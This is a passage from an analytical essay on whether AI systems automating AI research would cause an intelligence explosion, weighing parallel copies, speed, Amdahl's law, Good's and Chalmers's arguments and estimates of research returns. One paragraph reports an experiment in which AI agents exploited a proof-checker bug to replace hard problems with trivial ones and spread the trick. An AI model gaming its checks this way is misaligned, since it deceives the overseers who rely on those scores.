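|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1 |
| 100 | 1× | 10 |
| 10 | 10× | 32 |
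| 1 | 100× | 100 |

All the rows after the first involve the same total amount of thinking. A hundred copies that start work on Monday morning all begin with what is known at that point. Several of them will try the same obvious idea, and none can start from a result that another will not reach until Thursday. A single researcher running a hundred times faster does a century of work in a year, and each step can build on all the earlier steps.

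Sotala pointed out that even a mind running 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine a mind running sixty times faster, which would do an hour's worth of thinking every minute.

In this example, doubling the speed is worth as much as having four times as many copies. A developer should therefore be willing to use up to four times as much computing power per worker to make workers run twice as fast. But speed may be harder to increase than the number of copies. Sotala noted that computers had recently improved mostly by doing more things at once, and much less by doing each thing faster. Chips also run language models most cheaply when they handle many requests together, which slows down each request. Cheaper hardware may therefore allow many more copies but only a little more speed.

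The advantage of speed also disappears quickly once researchers have to wait for something. Suppose that a researcher spends 10 percent of the time waiting for experiments and the rest thinking. Thinking a hundred times faster shrinks the 90 percent to 0.9 percent, but leaves the waiting unchanged:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2

The result is slightly worse than the tenfold gain from a hundred copies at normal speed. The copies can all wait for their experiments at the same time, if there are enough chips to run them. The two gains are equal when waiting takes up about 9 percent of working time. Above that, a hundred copies beat a hundredfold speed, even with the heavy losses from parallel work assumed here. Mathematicians might well spend less than 9 percent of their time waiting, but researchers who train large models spend much more.

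### Learning once for every copy

Human scientists spend part of their careers in education. As a field advances, each generation must learn more before it can contribute, which Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 growth paper, called the burden of knowledge. Someone who reaches the frontier at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years for research. Someone who reaches it at 30 has 35, an eighth less. Patel observed that top achievers in many fields are getting older, and suggested that the burden of knowledge might be the reason.

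The economist Ajay Agrawal and two colleagues built a similar limit into a growth model, which Trammell and Korinek summarise. When humanity has A ideas, each researcher can use only A^(1−β) of them. If β is one half, a researcher can use 100 ideas when there are 10,000, or 1 percent. When there are a million, a researcher can use 1,000, which is ten times as many but only 0.1 percent of the total. In one version of the model, discoveries rise in proportion to the number of ideas each researcher can use, which gives Jones's equation again.

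Tools that let researchers use more of what is already known would lower β. In Jones's equation, cutting β from one half to one quarter would double the long-run growth rate of technology. Trammell and Korinek say search engines and online libraries may already have lowered β. But growth in the richest economies did not visibly speed up as a result, which is a reason to doubt that access to knowledge was the main limit.

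Training goes further than a search engine, because the model takes in the literature instead of looking it up. Developers also need to do a longer training run only once for every copy of the model to benefit, whereas an extra year of study for each of a thousand human scientists takes a thousand person-years away from research.

Aghion and colleagues agree that the burden of knowledge may not hold back an AI that can understand much more of it than a person can. But ideas can also get harder to find because researchers discover the easy ones first, which economists call "fishing out". They write that better fishermen would not change "what is in the pond". The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured combines both effects. If AI escapes the burden of knowledge, the human figures overstate how quickly AI research will get harder, but they do not show by how much.

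Sharing what a copy learns after training is harder. Patel imagined a central model, called "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, that sends out specialised copies and later absorbs everything they have learned. It might do this by reading written summaries, exchanging internal representations with the copies, or editing the model's weights. Sotala thought minds might exchange skills as self-contained modules, but only if skills can be separated that cleanly and the minds are easy to modify.

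Today's developers mostly use slower methods to pass on what each copy learns. Copies can leave written notes for one another, and records of their work can go into the next round of training. A copy of a language model generally needs a note even to retain what it learned the day before, which a human scientist would remember. Copies working as AI researchers therefore already share all of their training but only part of what they learn on the job.

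### How parallel work loses efficiency

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that losses of this sort will prevent a runaway loop of AI self-improvement. His essay *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) lists three conditions for such a loop: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must make the next one larger, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI, and he expects very rapid progress in 2026. But he thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

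One of Lambert's arguments is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one system. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a useful one, is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of machine-learning models, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he did his job.

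He considers the diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel an even bigger problem. Copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions and make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses one flaw in ten. Two reviewers whose errors are independent will both miss only one in a hundred, but if copies always miss the same flaws, a thousand of them will still miss one in ten.

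Copies of an AI may all have the same ideas, which is a serious objection to Patel's use of the historical record. He cites evidence going back thousands of years that larger populations produce more ideas, and expects AI firms to benefit in the same way from having millions of workers. But in Kremer's model a larger population has more ideas because each person has a separate chance of finding one, so a million copies that all have the same idea would add only one.

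Developers can create some of the missing variety by giving copies different instructions, training them for different specialities, or mixing models from several companies. Patel expected specialised copies, because deep skills take up more room in a model than facts do. These measures should reduce the overlap, though specialists trained from the same original will probably keep some of its blind spots.

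Someone also has to find work for all the copies and check what they produce. Lambert describes a researcher who moves from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents, which is a large gain. Some people could get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Checking is also hard to scale, since one person who spends 15 minutes on each result can check only 32 in an eight-hour day.

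OpenAI's own researchers appear to be at the lower end of that range. The typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, according to Tunguz's (2026) account of the company's September 2026 report on its internal agents. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, reports that the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock. Running time is also weak evidence of how much useful research the agents did, so the figure should not be read as three extra colleagues per researcher.

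Patel would solve the management problem by copying the managers too. A human chief executive cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI executive could review every piece of code and plan every product. They would also share the company's goals, which would remove much of the trouble caused by employees pursuing their own interests. Sotala made a similar point about teams, where people are tempted to let others do the work and often misunderstand each other. Copies with the same goals and concepts should be less prone to both problems.

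Lambert expects AI managers to run out of good tasks too. He is probably right that copying managers does not by itself create more worthwhile questions. But his figures describe how much one person can direct, which is limited by that person's attention, and copying removes that kind of limit. His objection is strongest where the work cannot be divided.

Both Lambert and Sotala describe that case with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

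1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

For a job that is 90 percent divisible, the law gives a very different picture from the square-root rule.

| Copies | Gain under the square-root rule | Gain under Amdahl's law, 90 percent divisible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 5.3× |
| 100 | 10× | 9.2× |
| 10,000 | 100× | just under 10× |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000× | 10× |

The two rules give nearly the same output for a hundred copies, so which one applies to a million could not be determined from experience with teams of that size. If research as a whole follows Amdahl's law, AI workers beyond the first few hundred add almost nothing, whereas under the square-root rule every hundredfold increase in the workforce multiplies output by ten.

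Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl that people with more processors usually take on larger problems instead of doing the old one faster, and that the extra work is mostly divisible. In the same way, ten thousand AI researchers could work on a hundred projects at once. That helps as long as there are a hundred projects worth doing and they don't all depend on the same missing result. Faster copies would also help by shortening the time spent thinking in steps that must be done in order.

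### Running copies uses scarce chips

Copying an AI researcher costs little compared with raising and educating a person, but each copy occupies chips for as long as it works. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents was $14 a day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz. By late August it had reached roughly $600, according to a chart in the company's report described by Willison (2026). Spending had risen about fortyfold in five months, to a rate of around $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison's best guess was that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model made researchers want to use more computing power.

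Companies also need those chips for paying customers and for experiments. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In ten of the interviews, limited computing power came up as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One participant suggested $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would gain more by using its models for research than by renting them out, although other participants thought investors would insist on revenue.

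Lambert adds that people will still decide who gets the chips, and that research leaders will disagree about which projects to back. He thinks this will slow progress slightly. It could matter more for the most ambitious work, because he doubts that a company would let AI systems experiment entirely on their own with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

The number of copies at the start depends on how many chips exist when the first capable model arrives. Sotala described a "hardware overhang", in which hardware improves for years while software lags behind. The first AI able to do a researcher's job would then need far less computing power than was available, so its developers could run a huge number of copies almost immediately. If the chips are already in use, the developers will have to take them from other work or wait for new ones.

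## Improving the mind that does the research

In the arguments so far, AI researchers become more numerous and faster, but no better at research. Human scientists have likewise improved writing, mathematics, laboratories, computers and almost everything else they use for research, but they had to work with the brain that evolution gave them. AI research is different because its subject is the design of AI, so an AI that finds a better training method has improved the next researcher to work on the problem. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, wrote that such a machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

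Thinking better is different from thinking faster. Yudkowsky's chip designers sped up with every round, but they never had an idea that a patient human engineer would have missed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and notes that it could happen without any growth in intelligence, and vice versa. Speed gains would also make intelligence grow faster. If physics allowed it and each new generation were 10 percent more intelligent as well as twice as fast, intelligence and speed would both grow without limit in the same few years.

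### Good's argument and the step that carries it

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the original argument for an intelligence explosion. It has five steps, though Good left the fourth implicit:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
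3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, because a machine could be better at design than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers answers this objection for the first round by arguing that if people designed the machine, and it can design something better than people can, then it can design something better than itself. But Good compared his machine with one clever person, while it takes a large company to build a leading AI model. The machine would have to outdo the whole company, perhaps by running as many copies of itself as the company has employees.

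Chalmers's own version has three premises. The first is that people will build human-level AI. The second is that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Soon" means within decades, and each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevents it.

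He supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can refine the process to produce geniuses. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Developers built today's language models with machine learning, so this part of his argument has held up well.

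The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's claim that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows about 117-fold in 50 generations. But Chalmers also describes a case of diminishing returns, in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then levels off at about 21 percent.

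Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system and for perhaps a hundred rounds, which is easier to believe than a universal law. Whether it holds also depends on how one measures intelligence. He concedes that an argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale where each tenfold increase counts as one more point.

Chalmers had already listed Thorstad's objection, that intelligent systems may not be good designers, among the ways the thesis could fail. He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability. Increases in it must also lead to increases in the other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, separates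 an AI agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A fixed improver can produce better and better agents. For example, a training program might produce ever stronger chess players, none of which could help to improve the program. Gains compound only if the agents also become better at proposing, testing and selecting changes.

### Effort divided by resistance

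Nick Bostrom expresses the rate at which an AI's intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it (optimisation power) divided by its resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). Once an AI does most of the work on itself, effort rises with its intelligence, and the rate of improvement then depends on how resistance changes.

Bostrom expects low resistance partly because there is spare hardware and ready-made content for an AI to absorb. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, objects that both are one-off gains that have probably already been used up. It concludes that the case for a fast takeoff has to rest on an enormous increase in effort.

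Bostrom's assumption that resistance falls as intelligence rises is more plausible than it sounds, because he counts improvement in units rather than percentages. One more unit is a 1 percent gain at 100 units but only a 0.1 percent gain at 1,000, so the effort per unit can fall even while each percentage gain gets harder. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each time chip density doubled, research effort rose by about 16 percent and the number of transistors gained each year doubled, so the effort per added transistor fell by about 42 percent.

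Correcting Bostrom's mistaken assumption that effort on chips was constant therefore makes the fall in resistance only somewhat smaller. Growth would still accelerate if effort rose at the same rate as chip density. But in the US economy as a whole, resistance per unit roughly quadruples with each doubling of productivity, so growth would slow if effort rose at the same rate as productivity.

Thorstad's point that transistors are not units of intelligence is a more serious problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains. A post on Princeton's CITP Blog considers the case where machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, so that the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with a million units of intelligence would then improve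 only twice as fast as one with a thousand, and intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The post calls such returns very plausible but cannot show that machine design has them.

### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky uses the evolution of human intelligence to argue against steeply diminishing returns on improving minds. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times the design effort of the one before, evolution should have slowed drastically as brains improved. But on the usual dates, the changes from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took very roughly two million years. People can do things that chimpanzees can't, such as build cities, with brains only about three times as large. Perhaps modest changes to an AI's design could also produce large gains in ability.

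Much more than the brain separates city-builders from chimpanzees. Anatomically modern humans lived for most of their history with tools that hardly changed, so a modern brain was not enough to produce cities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) distinguishes genetic improvement from cultural improvement, which stores the results of earlier thinking in books, tools and teaching, and from cooperative improvement, which lets people specialise. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with every physics text to hand. The paper attributes most of the recent growth in human abilities to culture and cooperation. Population also grew, and in Kremer's model this alone would have sped up discovery.

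Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much selection for intelligence took place. Once early humans had language and better tools, intelligence may have become more useful, and natural selection would then have favoured it more strongly, so the later of two equal intervals could have involved much more selection. Yudkowsky calls the short form of his argument "incredibly oversimplified", but says that a fuller analysis of selection pressure reaches roughly the same conclusion. The sample is also biased, because only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. We would therefore observe a successful history even if such histories were extremely rare.

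Still, culture alone cannot explain human progress, because a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a scientist. Some change in the brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge over generations, and evolution produced it without foresight. This is fair evidence that returns to improving a mind do not collapse below human level, but much weaker evidence about the levels above. The most valuable effect of the change may have been to give humans access to culture, a gain that language models cannot get a second time because they already learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

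Yudkowsky also makes an argument from human history that does not depend on fossils. People used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further progress, but they could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level methods of thinking. An AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents of all three. The human record therefore comes from a feedback loop in which progress did not improve the underlying mind, so we cannot use it to estimate how strong that effect would be.

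### Does civilisation already improve itself?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras library, denied that anything important was missing from the human pattern. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that human intelligence depends on its surroundings and that most of it lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. On that view, recursive self-improvement began long ago. In passages that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that civilisation has kept improving itself at a roughly linear pace, and that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions prevent such systems from exploding. He explained on the AI Podcast that no system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

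Chollet also argued that exceptional intelligence achieves little by itself. In an extract in Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that there is no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 are more likely to have a great impact on their field than those with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126. Chollet put the number of living people who score 170 or more at about 50,000, and doubted that many of them would solve a problem even a tenth as significant as the structure of DNA.

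Examples like Feynman prove little, because people with very high IQ scores are so rare. More than 3,000 times as many people score above 130 as above 170. Even if people above 170 were a hundred times as likely to make a great discovery as the others above 130, they would make only about 3 percent of the whole group's great discoveries. IQ differences are also differences between brains of nearly the same design, so they are weak evidence about what a different design could do.

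Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower, with an almost supernatural ability to shape the environment. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Someone from 1517 might likewise think the civilisation of 2017 had magic. Yudkowsky added that self-improvement is only one way for abilities to rise quickly, since programs had recently made very fast progress at Go without redesigning themselves.

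The comparison with chimpanzees is a good answer to the claim that surroundings matter more than brains, because humans and chimpanzees shared the same planet. But the comparison with 1517 supports Chollet, since brains hardly changed over the next 500 years and all of the "magic" came from civilisation.

Chollet's claim that progress is steady also depends on how one measures it. Crivello objects that civilisation has "already gone exponential", and the long record of economic output supports him. Progress may well look linear if one counts major scientific discoveries, but sustaining that pace took a rapidly growing number of scientists.

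Chollet's point about bottlenecks is the most useful part of his case, but it does not clearly support his conclusion. If the part of a system that goes unimproved becomes the bottleneck, then human brains are an obvious candidate for what has held civilisation back. Better minds would remove that limit, and progress would then speed up until it reached another, so the gain would depend on how far away the next limit was.

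### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

If Chollet is right, a single number for "intelligence" may hide a bottleneck within AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models.

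Jones's equation adds all research effort into one total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

In Tadepalli's model, the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed, and a lack of progress on some research tasks holds back the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is therefore below one. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers, and α (alpha) the share of tasks that AI can do. Research output then has two upper limits:

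output ≤ L + X

output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first limit is the total supply of labour. The second is the most that the human team can support when AI labour is unlimited but some tasks still need people. The table applies the model with Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61. Each figure is a multiple of what the human team would produce alone.

| AI labour, relative to the human team | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
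|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | about 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 99 percent of the tasks but supplies no more labour than the human team, output only doubles. As AI takes on more kinds of work, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing time. A large increase in output therefore requires increasing both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour.

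For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each part must also improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The exponents λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's equation. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The capability return is the number of times the second upper limit, the one that people impose, doubles for the same increase in effort. Both returns must be above one, because if either is below one, it eventually slows growth, however high the other is.

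Tadepalli estimated capability using measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. From these measurements and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each time the length doubles, AI automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He attributed a little under half of the growth in length to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.

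Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both ranges of uncertainty extend well below one, and both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency has the lower return, as it did in 80 percent of the simulations. Even so, published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and he measured some of the growth rates over different years.

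The model also leaves out the machine that Good had in mind. In it, once AI can do a task, any further improvement counts as efficiency, so an AI with brilliant judgement about which research to pursue is equivalent to a larger number of adequate ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model never reaches full automation either, and it omits the computing power that experiments need. It is a good guide to a period in which AI takes over human research tasks one after another, but a poor guide to what happens after AI surpasses human researchers.

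### Routes and limits above human level

*From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, covers that later period. Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks. They reserve artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that, in almost every field, can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

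They describe four routes from one to the other:

- Developers keep adding computing power and data and building larger models.
- Someone discovers a fundamentally different kind of algorithm.
- Large numbers of AI systems work together and achieve more than any one of them could.
- AI systems take over more of AI research, in a recursive loop.

Progress could follow several of these paths at once. One of them, working in large groups, does not require any single AI to surpass a person. Genewein and colleagues think that even if every AI stopped improving at human level, millions of fast copies might still add up to superintelligence, provided that groups of similar systems cooperate well. AI could therefore surpass human level collectively even if the proportionality thesis fails. Genewein and colleagues see no historical precedent for forecasting the recursive loop, and they consider anything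 from an early fizzle to explosive growth possible.

The loop could take the same three forms as human improvement. AI systems can edit their own code and training methods quickly, so changes in basic design may matter much more for them than they have for humans. But a system can also improve a great deal without redesign. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by learning from its own games, while its design stayed fixed. Language models might make similar gains by learning from their own best outputs.

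Theory gives little reason to expect a ceiling at human level. Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors, defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which achieves the highest possible average score over all tasks that a computer can represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it, and they get better with more computing power. However, the simplest approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to keep improving at a steady rate. AIXI therefore counts against the first way Chalmers's thesis might fail, an upper limit close to human intelligence, but diminishing returns remain possible.

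Even a superintelligence would face other kinds of limits. It could not send signals faster than light or play provably perfect chess, and it would have to wait for physical experiments to finish. But as Genewein and colleagues point out, such limits rarely determine what a system could achieve in practice. For example, programs already play superb chess without searching every possible game.

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks. Some are familiar, such as shortages of data and money, but two others bear directly on whether a mind can improve itself. One is the "abstraction barrier", the idea that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, with as much text as today's models get. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason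 its way to general relativity.

Nobody has run that test at full scale. AI systems have proved major new theorems, including one showing that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite in finite time. Training on human work therefore does not prevent original results. But a proof can be new without requiring new concepts, so these results don't rule out the narrower form of the barrier.

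The other bottleneck is evaluation, because a self-improving system needs some way to tell whether a change has made it better. Existing tests become less useful once systems outperform the people who wrote the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If developers had used the checker's scores to choose which agents to build on, they would have favoured the ones that exploited the bug.

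## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves

Even an AI system that can tell good changes from bad ones may find each improvement harder to discover than the last. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to understand more, and he called this the "complexity brake". Nathan Lambert, who cites Allen in Interconnects, expects it to strongly offset the gains from better models. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the effort needed for further gains will probably rise as AI becomes more capable.

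Even if ideas get harder to find, progress could still speed up, because the AI systems doing the research are improving too. METR (2026) focuses on how strongly AI models feed back into building better models. Progress will keep speeding up only if AI adds to research capacity faster than the work gets harder.

### The threshold

Jones's equation turns that comparison into a single number. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training computation developers need to reach a given level of capability. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour, L, is then proportional to A. If we choose units so that L equals A, the equation becomes:

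growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, every improvement in A raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. When β is larger, every improvement lowers it. The ratio of the two exponents is the return to research:

r = λ / β

Here r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above one. Trammell and Korinek give the same condition for the case where machines do all the research but none of the production, since their β/λ equals 1/r.

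Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a simple example to illustrate the threshold for a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The tipping point is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

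The next table covers three values of r, with λ set to one and the first doubling set to take a month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it, which is 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7 and 0.82 times at r = 1.4.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 41 days | 30 days | 25 days |
| 3rd | 55 days | 30 days | 20 days |
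| 4th | 74 days | 30 days | 17 days |
| 5th | 100 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| 10th | 440 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| All ten | 4.5 years | 10 months | 4.8 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient. At r = 1.4, the total time for any number of doublings stays below 5.6 months, so the equation gives infinite efficiency by then. Physical limits would reduce r long before that, so the column is only useful while r stays roughly constant.

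The threshold depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed also depends on λ itself, which is lower when parallel researchers duplicate more of one another's work. If λ is one half and r is still 1.4, each doubling takes 91 percent as long as the last instead of 82 percent, and the limit rises from 5.6 months to almost 11.

### Growth below the threshold

Human fields can grow for a very long time with r below one. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about one third for the US economy as a whole. When people do the research and the research workforce grows steadily, technology grows at r times the workforce's growth rate, whether r is one third or five, so there is no threshold at r = 1.

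Once AI supplies the labour, the same r determines whether growth speeds up or slows toward zero. With an r of one third and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would take four times as long as the one before. A forecaster can therefore take r from the human record, if the measurement is good enough, but not the historical growth rate.

A loop below the threshold would still respond to help from outside. Suppose that the stock of chips keeps growing, so that AI labour rises with both chips and efficiency. On a steady path:

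growth of efficiency = r × (growth of efficiency + growth of chips)

Rearranging shows that efficiency grows r/(1−r) times as fast as the stock of chips. If chips double once a year, efficiency doubles 2.3 times a year when r is 0.7, but only once every two years when r is 1/3. Small differences in r matter much more near the threshold than far below it.

Automating research could also bring a one-off jump in speed. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and guesses that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. If the doubling time fell to one month and r was 0.7, the first five doublings in the table would still make algorithms 32 times more efficient in about ten months. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with a year of present-day progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The slowdown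 would come afterwards, when AI could already do all of its own research.

### Estimates from counts of researchers

Researchers cannot yet measure r for fully automated research, so they estimate it from fields where people did the work. The simplest method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers. In a 2024 survey, *Estimating idea production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI compared this method with more careful statistical ones.

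Forethought relies mainly on Epoch's estimates, along with a rough one of its own for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |
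| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, its algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months. Epoch estimates r at 1.4, which means that each doubling took about 64 percent more work than the last. That is well below 100 percent, the point at which a self-improving system would stop speeding up. But Epoch's range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are also compatible with self-improvement that slows down. For language models, efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and a preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested that r is at least as high as for image recognition.

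The figure for algorithms in general rests on much weaker evidence. Across many types of algorithm, the median improvement on large problems was 28 percent a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees both grew by about 7 percent a year, a ratio of about 4. But few programmers or graduates work on improving algorithms, and nearly half of the types of algorithm hardly improved.

Forethought then raises its estimate of r for AI. Better training methods combined with other gains, such as fine-tuning and faster text generation, might double r. New abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. With these corrections, Forethought's best guess is between 1 and 4. It later corrects for a fixed stock of computing power, which lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2.

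The range makes the measured evidence look stronger than it is. A count of researchers treats everyone in a field as equally productive. If a fast-growing field took in many beginners, real effort rose more slowly than the headcount, and r was higher than the estimate. Both doublings are also judgements, not measurements, and without them the image-recognition range includes values above and below one.

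Epoch measured how much computing power developers need to *train* an image-recognition system, but the threshold depends on how much research a fixed set of chips can do, which depends partly on the computing power needed to *run* a trained model. When training takes less computing power, developers can train larger and more capable models, but it is uncertain how much more research these would do. Estimates of r from human research also include the burden of knowledge, which AI researchers may largely avoid.

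### How r could change

Even a correct estimate of r would apply only for a time. If there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, r must fall to zero as algorithms approach that limit. Like Genewein and colleagues, Forethought doubts that the limit is just above human level. It adds that the earlier AI takes over its own research, the more likely r is to be above one then, because more easy discoveries will remain.

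Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold from the theory of unstable systems. His "reproduction number" works like the one for an epidemic, which spreads when each case causes more than one other:

reproduction number = (research gain × share that survives) / rise in difficulty

The research gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share that survives is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing and into the next model. If nothing is lost and AI does all the research, the reproduction number equals r. If r is 1.4 but only 60 percent of each gain survives, the reproduction number is 0.84 and the loop weakens.

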